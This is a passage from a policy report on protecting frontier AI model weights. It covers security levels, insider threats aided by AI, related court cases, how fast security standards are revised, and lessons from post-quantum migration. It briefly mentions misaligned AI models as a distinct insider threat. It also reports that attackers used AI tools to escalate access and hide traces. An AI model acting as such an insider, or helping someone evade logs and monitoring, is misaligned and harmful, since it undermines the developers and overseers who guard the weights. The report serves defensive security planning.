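The cheapest option is to add controls only for the vectors that changed. Against the ten criminals, a developer would add layers of defence, hardware limits and better-protected logs, but not investor vetting. This approach needs up-to-date scores for each vector, which somebody would have to produce. It could also leave gaps, because RAND placed some measures in its levels for reasons that no single vector captures, such as the need for one defence to hold when another fails. Separate scores miss attacks that combine several vectors.

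For now, the evidence favours adding controls to SL3 for specific attack vectors, provided that RAND or another body publishes them as a dated revision. SL3 would then still protect against criminals, as promised, and readers could tell which version a developer has met. Moving criminals as a group to OC4 would make sense if AI made them better at most kinds of attack, but the evidence so far mainly concerns software.

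The order of work matters whichever response a developer chooses. Nevo and colleagues generally advise organisations to get one level working well before they spend on the next, but say those that need several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest. Better logs and tighter approval rules are mostly changes to software and procedure. Hardware-enforced limits and isolated storage may require changes to the data centre itself, so a developer that waits for proof that criminals have large numbers of zero-days would start its slowest work last.

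## How does AI assistance change the threat from insiders?

The case for moving defences into SL3 rests mostly on the threat from outsiders who attack through software. Insiders are already past many of those defences. But most insiders are not hackers, and an insider with some access who wants to steal a model still has to copy its weights to a machine outside the company. AI can supply some of the skill this takes.

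### What an insider lacks

A researcher may be able to run experiments on a frontier model without having permission to read its weight files. To steal them, she would have to widen her access, move a very large file past the company's transfer limits and avoid notice. Few researchers have the security expertise to do this. She could bring in someone who does, but an accomplice might report her. An AI model can give her advice and labour without involving anyone else.

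The best evidence that AI helps with these steps comes from attacks by outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals using its Claude models went from a single stolen developer token (a digital key to an employee's account) to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An insider doesn't need to steal such a key. A Russian espionage operation used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild it if they had.

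These cases are weaker evidence about theft at a frontier developer. The victims Anthropic describes include an airline, an energy company and several software vendors, which may have had much less protection than SL3 requires. An insider also has to worry less about malware detection than about monitoring for unusual activity on an employee's account.

AI probably gives little help to a senior engineer who already knows the systems, but it could help a contractor or an employee in a less technical job much more, so more people may be able to attempt a theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders who can reach the weights from the threats it covers, partly on the grounds that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal them. That reasoning would be weaker if AI increased the number.

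A criminal who fails at one company can move on to another, but an employee who is caught loses her access and may go to prison, so her chance of success on a single attempt matters most. Suppose she must widen her access, move the file and avoid notice, and each step has a 20 percent chance of success. She would succeed 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If AI raised each chance to 50 percent, she would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, about 16 times as often. These figures are invented, and the three chances would not really be independent, but the example shows how moderate help at every step multiplies.

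### Where insiders sit in the tiers

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that meets SL2 therefore makes no claim to be secure against its own staff. Google DeepMind's framework pairs SL2 with models that could help significantly with cyberattacks, so a model that could make insiders more dangerous can be protected at a level that isn't meant to stop them.

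At SL3, insiders are in the same attacker class (OC3) as crime syndicates, though they usually lack the syndicates' skill. An employee with capable AI agents has both an insider's access and some of that skill. RAND bases each score on whichever member of the class is best at a given attack. For most hacking vectors that is presumably the syndicate, so the score stays the same when insiders improve.

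RAND's general advice does allow for attackers who combine insider access with strong hacking ability. It tells developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, and gives this as a main reason for requiring more than one layer of defence. That advice still holds when insiders become more skilled. But a developer that works through the scores one at a time could check its defences against a syndicate and against an unskilled employee without ever checking them against an employee with a syndicate's hacking ability.

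Insiders also differ from one another in what they lack:

| Insider | Already has | What AI could add | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Access, but no wish to steal | New ways to make mistakes, such as giving an AI agent too many permissions | None for the insider, some for outsiders who exploit the mistake |
| Disgruntled | Access and a motive, but usually no help | Expertise at every step | Largest |
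| Recruited by criminals or a rival company | Access and the recruiter's money, perhaps also its skill | Guidance, if the recruiter has no specialists | Moderate |
| State-directed | Access and an intelligence service's training and tools | Help with getting hired and doing the job | Small in skill, larger in numbers |

Disgruntled insiders probably gain the most because they have no other help. AI could also shorten the time between a grievance and a theft, leaving colleagues less time to notice a problem. Insiders recruited by a capable syndicate gain less, but a small group with good AI tools might now find it worthwhile to bribe an employee it could not have guided before. This ranking is an inference from what each kind of insider lacks, and there are too few public cases to test it.

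### Cases in court

The case closest to this mechanism involves government contractors rather than an AI company. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies. In February 2025, the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting. Over the next several hours, they deleted about 96 government databases, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*.

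About one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb Akhter allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear system logs, according to court documents cited in the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, and a jury convicted Sohaib Akhter of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other charges in May. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists Muneeb's sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026.

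AI played only a small part in this case. The brothers did the damage with access that still worked after they were fired, and one of them allegedly asked an AI tool how to hide it afterwards. Someone without the skill to avoid notice would ask that sort of question. The question also became evidence against him, which is a risk of using an AI tool that keeps records. An insider who ran an open-weight model on a personal computer would leave no such record with an AI company.

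The main conviction for theft from an AI developer involved no apparent use of AI. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period, he secretly took part in two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. Ding took no model weights, and he needed little technical skill to copy documents he could already open.

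Contractors can be insiders too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They then used the models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained it within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody took model weights, and there is no sign that the contractors needed AI to find the flaw. But Anthropic learned of the misuse from a tip, which is a poor sign for monitoring that has to catch more skilled insiders.

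### North Korean workers

The clearest use of AI by insiders comes before they are hired. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how two men used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to help such workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The men ran "laptop farms" that made the workers appear to be in the United States.

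Some of the workers also stole from their employers. The Justice Department reports that the thefts included export-controlled military technology and virtual currency. Between January and April 2024, one worker accessed files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. Among these prosecutions, this is the closest the scheme has come to an AI developer.

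BleepingComputer's *US disrupts North Korean IT worker "laptop farm" scheme in 16 states* reports that North Korean IT workers used AI tools to help create false identities. Fortune reports that they also use AI to disguise their faces and fabricate work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) lists a North Korean employment fraud among the operations that misused Claude.

It is hard to tell how much AI has added to this fraud, which worked before capable AI tools were common. According to the Justice Department, a website was helping overseas workers buy or rent stolen identities from 2021. AI may mainly let the same workers apply for more jobs and hold them for longer.

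The scheme supports RAND's decision to score states higher than syndicates on candidate placement. It doesn't show that syndicates can now do the same, although a criminal group could also rent identities. Most of the employers weren't guarding anything comparable to frontier weights, and a developer that meets candidates in person would be harder to fool.

None of these prosecutions involves an employee who used AI to steal model weights, but this is weak reassurance because court cases lag behind events. Ding finished uploading in April 2023, and a jury convicted him almost three years later. The Akhter brothers' case took about 15 months to reach its first verdict. A theft that relied on the AI tools of late 2026 might not appear in court until 2028 or later, and companies may never report or even notice some thefts.

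### Controls that hold against a skilled insider

Some defences work mainly because most employees don't know how to get around them. Others limit what a person can do regardless of skill, and these matter more if AI makes skill easy to obtain. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security among the areas that need work. RAND's SL3 already contains most of the relevant controls, and the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has stricter versions.

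The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the weights. If each person with access had a 0.1 percent chance per year of trying to steal them, the chance that at least one of 500 people would try in a given year would be about 39 percent. With 20 people it would be about 2 percent. Restricting access slows some research, such as studying how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, because it requires direct access to the weights. Researchers who lose that access have to wait for someone else to run their experiments.

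Narrow interfaces let people use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND recommends keeping the code that handles the weights as small as possible and offering only simple forms of access. Thiergart and colleagues go further and would ban interactive coding in the most protected area, so developers would have to test and sign every program before it runs there. A researcher could no longer try an idea on the weights and adjust it a minute later. Their proposal limits the slowdown by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Interfaces are still software, so an insider with AI agents might find a flaw in them, though keeping the code small leaves fewer flaws to find.

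Two-person approval means that a lone insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague, however good her tools are. The SL5 draft requires at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights to hold the highest level of clearance. The underlying US government guidance suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. AI weakens two-person approval if it helps an insider disguise a harmful change as a routine one and the second person approves it without a careful look. Requiring two people slows urgent repairs, and enough qualified people must be available at any hour.

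Physical limits on outgoing data slow a skilled insider as much as they slow an outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues place such a limit around the area that holds the weights. Transfers too large for the limit must leave on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. An insider could also carry the media out of the building, so each transfer needs two people and a record.

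### Vetting by sensitivity

Vetting aims at a person's reliability, so it doesn't depend on their lack of skill. Thiergart and colleagues sort every position into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure:

| Level | Obligations added | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks |
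| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Same form, deeper checks |
| SenL-4 | Two-person approval, notice of travel | Verified interviews with the person and their references |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Special handling rules, restrictions after leaving the company | Same interviews, with the most intensive monitoring |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

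The court cases suggest both the value and the limits of vetting. The Akhter brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation, so a basic criminal check before hiring might have kept them out. The SenL-3 rules are meant to uncover secret work for other companies, like Ding's, but they rely partly on employees telling the truth. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited, and say developers may need government help or new legal authority to stop the strongest states from placing or recruiting staff.

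Much of the burden falls on employees. The disclosure form is modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. Rules on foreign contacts and travel would most affect staff with family abroad, who make up a large share of AI researchers. The US guidance that the draft builds on recommends looking at personnel records, because conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent often come before insider crimes. It also warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers. Watching staff too closely could also cause some of this discontent.

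Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, as a distinct insider threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that such models inside government agencies can pose the same risk as human staff.

Developers can adopt some insider measures before SL3. At SL2, they could check criminal records, cut off employees' access before telling them they are fired, and require a second person to approve any copying of the weights. These steps cost little compared with a full vetting programme or isolated data centres. They would also give SL2 some protection against disgruntled employees, the insiders AI probably helps most.

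## How fast are security standards revised compared with AI progress?

Moving a defence to a lower tier means revising a standard, and the revision improves security only once organisations implement it. A standards body usually drafts and publishes a new text, then allows a transition period in which the old version is still accepted. Regulators, customers or auditors enforce the new version only after that period. The histories of four widely used standards show how long each stage can take.

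### Four revision histories

RAND adapted its 262-control version of SL3 from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST replaced revision 3, *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2009), with revision 4 in April 2013, less than four years later. NIST (2012) had opened the first draft of revision 4 for comment 14 months earlier.

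Revision 5 took much longer. The document history in NIST (2020) begins in February 2016 and lists drafts in August 2017 and March 2020 before the final text of September 23, 2020. NIST had planned to finish in March 2019, according to the Wikipedia article *NIST Special Publication 800-53*, which attributes the delay to a potential disagreement among federal bodies. Users of the catalogue waited almost seven and a half years between full revisions.

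NIST withdrew revision 4 (NIST, 2013) a year after revision 5 came out. Auditors didn't get the final procedures for checking the new controls until January 2022 (NIST, 2022), four months after the withdrawal.

NIST can also move quickly. *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a log that NIST still updates, shows that Release 5.2.0, a set of changes about software updates, went from draft to final text in 36 days in 2025, including two weeks for comment. President Trump had set a deadline of September 2 in an executive order, as Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* reports. The release added one control and two enhancements to existing controls, but NIST did not change the baselines, the sets of controls that a system needs by default, so no system needs the additions by default.

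Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and guards the keys. US agencies need modules that a laboratory has tested and a government programme has validated. Version 140-2 dated from 2001. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the Secretary of Commerce approved the replacement, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and the validation programme began accepting modules for it in September 2020. The programme issued the first certificates, for four Apple modules, in December 2022 (atsec, *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates*, 2022). The remaining 140-2 certificates stayed active until September 21, 2026, and agencies can keep using those modules in existing systems (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026).

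The requirements in FIPS 140-3 also predate its approval, because they come from an international standard published in 2012. A vendor that earned a certificate in late 2026 had met 14-year-old requirements.

Validation adds a delay whenever the technology changes. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025. Its validation certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). Customers who use the library as part of a supplier's product then have to wait for the supplier to release a new version.

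SP 800-171 lists the protections that contractors need when they hold sensitive government information on their own systems. The Defense Department's standard contract clause required contractors to follow whichever version was in force when the department invited bids. Less than two weeks before NIST published revision 3 in May 2024, the department fixed the requirement at revision 2, from 2020, to give contractors more time. Its contracting rules still cite revision 2.

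The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose on businesses by contract, changed on a more predictable timetable. The industry council that maintains it published version 4.0 in March 2022, retired version 3.2.1 two years later, and made many of the new requirements mandatory only in March 2025.

| Revision | Drafting | Transition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
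| SP 800-53, revision 5 | 55 months, or 37 from the August 2017 draft | 12 months until NIST withdrew revision 4 | Final checking procedures 16 months after publication |
| SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 | 36 days | None | No change to default controls |
| FIPS 140-3 | Requirements date from 2012 | 90 months until the last old certificates lapsed | First new certificates about 45 months after approval |
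| SP 800-171, revision 3 | 12 months from the first full draft | Not begun in defence contracts | Revision 2 still applies |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | More than two years | 24 months until the council retired version 3.2.1 | All requirements 36 months after publication |

Drafting is the longest stage only for SP 800-53. For the other standards, much of the delay comes after publication, while laboratories, auditors and suppliers adapt to the changes.

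### Why dividing one speed by the other misleads

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the 89 months between revisions 4 and 5 of SP 800-53 would contain about 19 doublings, and the 36 days NIST spent on Release 5.2.0 of the same catalogue would contain about a quarter of one. The comparison with AI progress therefore depends mostly on which interval is used. Nineteen doublings would make the tasks about 500,000 times longer, but that would not mean the controls had become 500,000 times weaker.

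Many controls work regardless of the attacker's skill. The Akhter brothers, for instance, used access that still worked after their employer fired them. A rule to cut off access before telling someone they are fired would have worked as well in 2013 as in 2026, and advances in AI don't make it outdated.

Standards also let organisations set many of the numbers. SP 800-53 calls for organisations to install security updates within a period they choose. A company can cut that period from 30 days to three without waiting for NIST to revise the standard, but it can also keep the period it chose in 2020 and still comply.

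A ratio based on publication dates can also understate how far standards lag behind AI. NIST published revision 3 of SP 800-171 in 2024, but a defence contractor in 2026 still works to the 2020 text. The relevant measure for security is how long it takes to change the particular requirement that AI has weakened and then get people to follow it.

### Four ways that requirements age

Some requirements last for decades while others go out of date within months, and they call for different methods of revision.

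| Type of requirement | Example | Effect of stronger AI attackers | Quickest way to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Nobody can copy the weights alone | Usually small | Often no change to the text |
| Numeric parameter | Install critical updates within seven days | Large where AI shortens the time an attack takes | Change the number |
| Named technology | A particular encryption algorithm | Little, until someone breaks it | Dated list of retired technologies |
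| Adversary assumption | Criminals lack zero-days in bulk | Large, and easy to overlook | New ratings of attackers |

Principles last longest because they state an outcome. According to NIST's *Summary of Significant Changes*, revision 5 reworded the controls to focus more on outcomes without changing their technical content. This wording is more durable, but users then have to work out what achieves the outcome against current attackers. For example, two-person approval still works as a principle, but the second person now needs to check more carefully.

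Numeric parameters go out of date fastest. A limit on outgoing data depends on the size of the model, and a patch deadline depends on how quickly attackers can use a newly published flaw. PCI DSS calls for penetration tests at least once a year, but at AISI's estimated rate, the length of task that AI can handle grows nearly sixfold in that time. Numeric parameters are also the easiest requirements to correct, since changing 21 days to seven in a standard requires no redesign.

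A technology named in a standard can work well until someone finds a way to break it. The threat quantum computers pose to today's encryption is an extreme case, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) identifies which algorithms have to go and what should replace them. Standards bodies can retire a technology without reissuing the standard that relies on it. NIST keeps a table of dates for when it stops accepting modules that use an older algorithm and when it moves existing certificates to its historical list. For one old version of RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature, those dates were August 31 and September 1, 2020.

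Assumptions about attackers are the hardest to keep current, because they are often missing from the list of controls. FIPS 140-2 did not require laboratories to test whether a module resisted non-invasive attacks, which read secrets from signals such as power use. FIPS 140-3 added this as a testable requirement at the higher levels, according to the security company Encryption Consulting. Modules never tested for this resistance could therefore hold active certificates until September 2026.

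Revising security standards often doesn't by itself keep them up to date with attackers strengthened by AI. None of Anthropic's four updates to its scaling policy after version 3.0 listed a change to the attackers the company plans for, and RAND rewrote the controls for SL3 without changing its attacker classes.

### Deadlines that tightened in 2026

A patch deadline is the clearest case of a standard changing because of AI. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for federal civilian agencies, started a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers have already used. Its directive gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the catalogue and six months for older ones, according to the security company Tenable. Each deadline began when CISA added the flaw, so the list could follow attackers' behaviour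 without a new directive, but the time allowed for fixes stayed fixed.

By 2026 CISA's acting chief and the US national cyber director were discussing cutting the federal patching window from two weeks to three days, according to a Reuters report cited in SecurityBuzz's *How AI Is Collapsing the Federal Patching Window*. On June 10, CISA (2026) replaced the old directive, citing as one reason the risk that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

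CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the new directive, bases each deadline on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker partial or total control?

CISA publishes its own answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a public identification number. Agencies have 3 to 60 days to fix a flaw, but can leave the least urgent ones until the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The deadline gets shorter if CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue, and longer if the agency takes the system off the internet.

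The directive tightened some deadlines and loosened many others. According to Tenable, CISA found in a trial at one large agency that about 1 percent of cases fell into the three-day class and more than 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. A stricter rule for the worst flaws therefore need not mean more work overall.

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 allows AI developers guarding frontier weights seven days for critical updates. A federal agency with an ordinary public website now has less time than that to fix its most dangerous flaws. The comparison is imperfect because RAND's deadline covers a wider range of updates, but it suggests that the deadline should be reviewed.

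Three days may still be too long. Some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. On average, attackers now exploit flaws before the flaws are publicly disclosed, according to researchers cited in a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. No patch deadline, however short, can stop such an attack. The law firm Wiley also points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that are exploited before being added to the catalogue, or flaws that have no patch. A developer needs other defences against these, such as independent layers of security.

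FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, also responded to CISA, in six days. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory on June 1, 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the start date forward to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027, after which it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. It also judged that the monthly scans used by most of its older certified services were insufficient.

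FedRAMP also added a rule, "Assume It's Automatable", that requires providers to treat every flaw as one that attackers can exploit automatically unless they have evidence otherwise. The rule directly changes what providers must assume about attackers. A similar rule for model weights might require a developer to assume that criminals can use the best open-weight model, unless the developer has evidence that they can't.

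According to the Jones Walker briefing, Apple has also responded to AI-assisted attacks by issuing security fixes separately instead of holding them for major software releases. Apple made this decision itself, without a standard requiring it.

### Changing the rules without a new edition

Standards bodies have several ways to make changes between editions, including interim releases. In November 2023, NIST added a control and three enhancements on digital identities and access tokens to SP 800-53 (NIST, 2020) without waiting for revision 6. NIST also publishes the catalogue in machine-readable formats, according to its announcement of Release 5.2.0, so a company can use software to compare the new version with the controls it already uses.

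An overlay adds to and adjusts a general catalogue for one kind of system. RAND's 2026 list for SL3 works much like one, since it adapts SP 800-53 to protecting model weights. RAND could tighten the data limits or logging rules in its list without NIST's agreement. But an overlay can also go out of date, and its users have to follow two documents that are revised on different schedules.

Supporting documents explain how to apply a standard and can be revised without changing it. ENISA's guidance on scoring attacks against hardware, for example, reached a second version after 18 months. This method suits assumptions about adversaries well, because a short paper could update the feasibility scores for criminals every few months without changing the definitions of the levels. But a buyer who sees only a certificate's name may not know which version of the guidance the evaluators used.

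Many statutes and contracts are even more flexible because they require "reasonable security" without listing any measures, so what counts as reasonable can change as attacks do. In a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, Jones Walker lawyers argue that AI has already changed it by making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. They cite a lone attacker who used AI agents to extort a global company in under 72 hours, an attack that would once have taken weeks. They expect that regulators, customers and litigants may come to demand that companies use AI to find their own weaknesses.

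These are lawyers' predictions, and neither article cites a court decision that adopts them. An open standard also gives a developer little help in advance, because a court usually decides what was reasonable after a breach, when the company can no longer recover its stolen weights. The standard works better as a backstop for companies that do only what an outdated list requires.

### Which institutions revise well

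Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND looked at how US security rules work in other industries. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health data, the electricity grid, defence contractors, cloud services and card payments, among others. They identified four elements that a regime needs:

- leadership and institutional capacity
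- security requirements
- ways to verify compliance
- enforcement

Where one element was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common. The study compares how regimes get companies to comply, not how quickly they revise their rules. Mitch and colleagues warn against treating the regimes as best practice, because each came out of its own political circumstances.

Their four elements still help explain the dates. NIST attributed the long queue for FIPS validations to limited resources, a problem of institutional capacity. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA's 2021 directive set deadlines but no penalty for missing them, so it was weak on enforcement. FedRAMP supplies some enforcement for cloud companies because it can revoke a certification they need to sell to the government. The fastest change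 in 2026 therefore came from CISA, which could rewrite the rule on its own authority, and FedRAMP, which could make companies follow it.

Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes for AI developers:

| Regime | Who would set the rules | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the US Commerce Department | Broadest coverage, with protection against states as a goal | Needs an act of Congress; heaviest burden on companies |
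| Authorisation for federal use | FedRAMP, with an extension for AI | Builds on an existing programme | Covers only developers that sell to the government |
| Industry certification | A consortium with standards committees | Direct technical expertise; companies can adapt the rules | Voluntary, so standards may be lenient |

An industry consortium could probably revise its rules fastest because it would not need a new law. But its members would be voting on costs they would have to pay, which gives them a reason to leave assumptions about adversaries unchanged. A government regime could more easily impose unwelcome changes, but its authority would depend on Congress, which let the legal authority for the chemical programme lapse in July 2023.

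The histories suggest that Congress, or a company's board, could fix the goal, such as stopping criminal syndicates, and leave the numbers and attacker ratings to a technical body that can change them within weeks. Mitch and colleagues propose something similar for their compulsory regime, which would combine prescribed measures, required outcomes and risk assessments. The technical body would need enough staff to keep the ratings current, and access to incident reports so that it doesn't have to rely on public cases.

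No organization today can both revise the security controls for model weights and require AI developers to use them. RAND can rewrite its SL3 controls whenever it has the evidence, but it can't make companies adopt them, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has committed to following RAND's lists. If RAND shortened its patch deadline from seven days to three, no AI developer would have to change anything.

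## What does post-quantum migration teach about preparing for stronger attackers?

A large enough quantum computer would break the encryption methods that protect most internet traffic. Nobody is known to have built one, but the US government has already set dates by which its agencies must replace those methods. The planning is based on comparing three lengths of time, an approach AI developers can adapt to protect model weights.

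### Why a future attack matters now

Most secure connections start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen (key establishment) and prove their identities to each other (digital signatures). The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in any practical time, but that a quantum computer could solve with Shor's algorithm. The two computers then use the shared key to encrypt their data with symmetric methods, which are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks and which NIST mostly doesn't expect to replace.

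According to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), a quantum computer able to break some of today's encryption could appear in the coming decade. Attackers can already copy encrypted data and store it until they can read it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Switching to better encryption in ten years would not protect the copies they already hold.

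Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time have to change even earlier than others. Moody and colleagues give the argument as an inequality, now known as Mosca's theorem. Migration is already late if

*X + Y > Z*

where *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years the migration takes, and *Z* is the number of years until an attacker has the quantum computer.

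Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 10 years, and a quantum computer is 15 years away. The first two periods add up to 20 years, so the hospital should have started replacing its encryption five years ago. Records sent in the first five years are safe, because their 10 years run out before the quantum computer arrives. Records sent between years 5 and 10 still use the old encryption and must stay secret past year 15, so anyone who copied them will be able to read them too soon. The number of years of exposed traffic equals the sum of the first two periods minus *Z*. These figures are invented, but a 10-year replacement is at the low end of the 10 to 20 years that Moody and colleagues say past encryption standards took to reach full use.

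Post-quantum migration is slow because an application can't use a new algorithm until its software libraries, network protocols, security hardware and digital certificates support it.

Signatures are less urgent. A login is secure if nobody can forge a signature at the time, so an attacker gains nothing by recording it and waiting. *X* is in effect zero, so migration is late only if *Y* exceeds *Z*. Moody and colleagues point out an exception for devices that check signatures on their software but can't change how they do so after leaving the factory. If such a device will still be in use when quantum computers arrive, its maker has to build in post-quantum signature checks from the start.

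### How the comparison became policy

The National Security Agency (NSA) announced its post-quantum requirements in 2022, two years before the algorithms were final. The requirements, called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), cover national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. Joyce, who spoke for the NSA, said it wanted owners of these systems "to plan and budget for the expected transition". The agency also told them not to put the new algorithms on working networks until official testing was complete, so they could prepare without committing to an unfinished design.

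NIST finalised its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). One covers key establishment and two cover signatures. The process took about 10 years. In November 2024, Moody and colleagues drafted a timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Regenscheid (2026), a co-author of that draft, says it proposed deprecating them after 2030 and banning them after 2035. An organisation may keep using a deprecated algorithm but has to weigh the risk itself.

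NIST had planned to ban the weaker versions of today's public-key methods from January 1, 2031. It now proposes only to deprecate them from that date, because organisations will be moving to post-quantum algorithms in the same period. The change would spare them from adopting longer keys and then replacing those.

On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which set earlier deadlines for civilian agencies' most valuable information and for systems where a breach would have a high impact. Agencies must change key establishment first and signatures a year later, the sequence that Mosca's theorem suggests. The White House also told regulators to propose a rule by December 19, 2026, that would require certain federal contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by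 the end of 2030.

| Date | Requirement | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must resist quantum attack | NSA |
| End of 2027 | NIST must finish a trial migration on some of its own systems | Executive order |
| 2030 | All equipment in national security systems should be able to use the new algorithms | NSA |
| End of 2030 | Key establishment in the most important civilian systems | Executive order |
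| After 2030 | Deprecation of weaker versions of the old algorithms | NIST draft |
| 2031 | All national security systems should resist quantum attack | NSA |
| End of 2031 | Signatures in the most important civilian systems | Executive order |
| After 2035 | Ban on the old public-key algorithms | NIST draft |

The NSA's dates come from slides by Stern (2026), who notes that particular products may have their own timelines. The requirement covers equipment already in use as well as new designs (NSA, 2024).

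### How the migration is going

Most of the replacement work lies ahead. OMB divides it into five phases and gives agencies 2026 and 2027 to plan and find where they use the old algorithms. Agencies had until October 22, 2026, to submit their plans. Pilots come next, then the priority systems, and the remaining systems can take until 2035. Earlier inventories identified old systems that would be too difficult or costly to convert, and OMB wants agencies to replace or retire any that can't support the new algorithms.

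The end of 2030 is a little over six years after NIST published the standards, while past changes took at least 10 years. Some supporting steps are behind. The publication list in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* still showed the timetable for the old algorithms as a draft in late August 2026. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027* reports that the National Information Assurance Partnership, which approves commercial products for national security systems, won't make CNSA 2.0 mandatory until January 1, 2028. That is a year after the NSA's date for new purchases.

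Testing is another bottleneck. Validating an encryption product under FIPS 140-3 took an average of 579 days in early 2024, according to a Keypair figure cited in *The 2027 Procurement Gate*. The executive order gives NIST until December 19, 2026, to revise the process to speed up validation.

Policymakers also planned for the possibility that they had chosen the wrong algorithms. OMB wants every system to have cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms with little disruption. Engineers provide this by keeping the choice of algorithm in a settings file, so an administrator can change it without a new software release. Agencies may also use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. OMB considers hybrids a costly stopgap because they add complexity and organisations will eventually have to remove the old algorithm.

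### The same three questions for model weights

Each quantity in Mosca's theorem has a counterpart for an AI developer:

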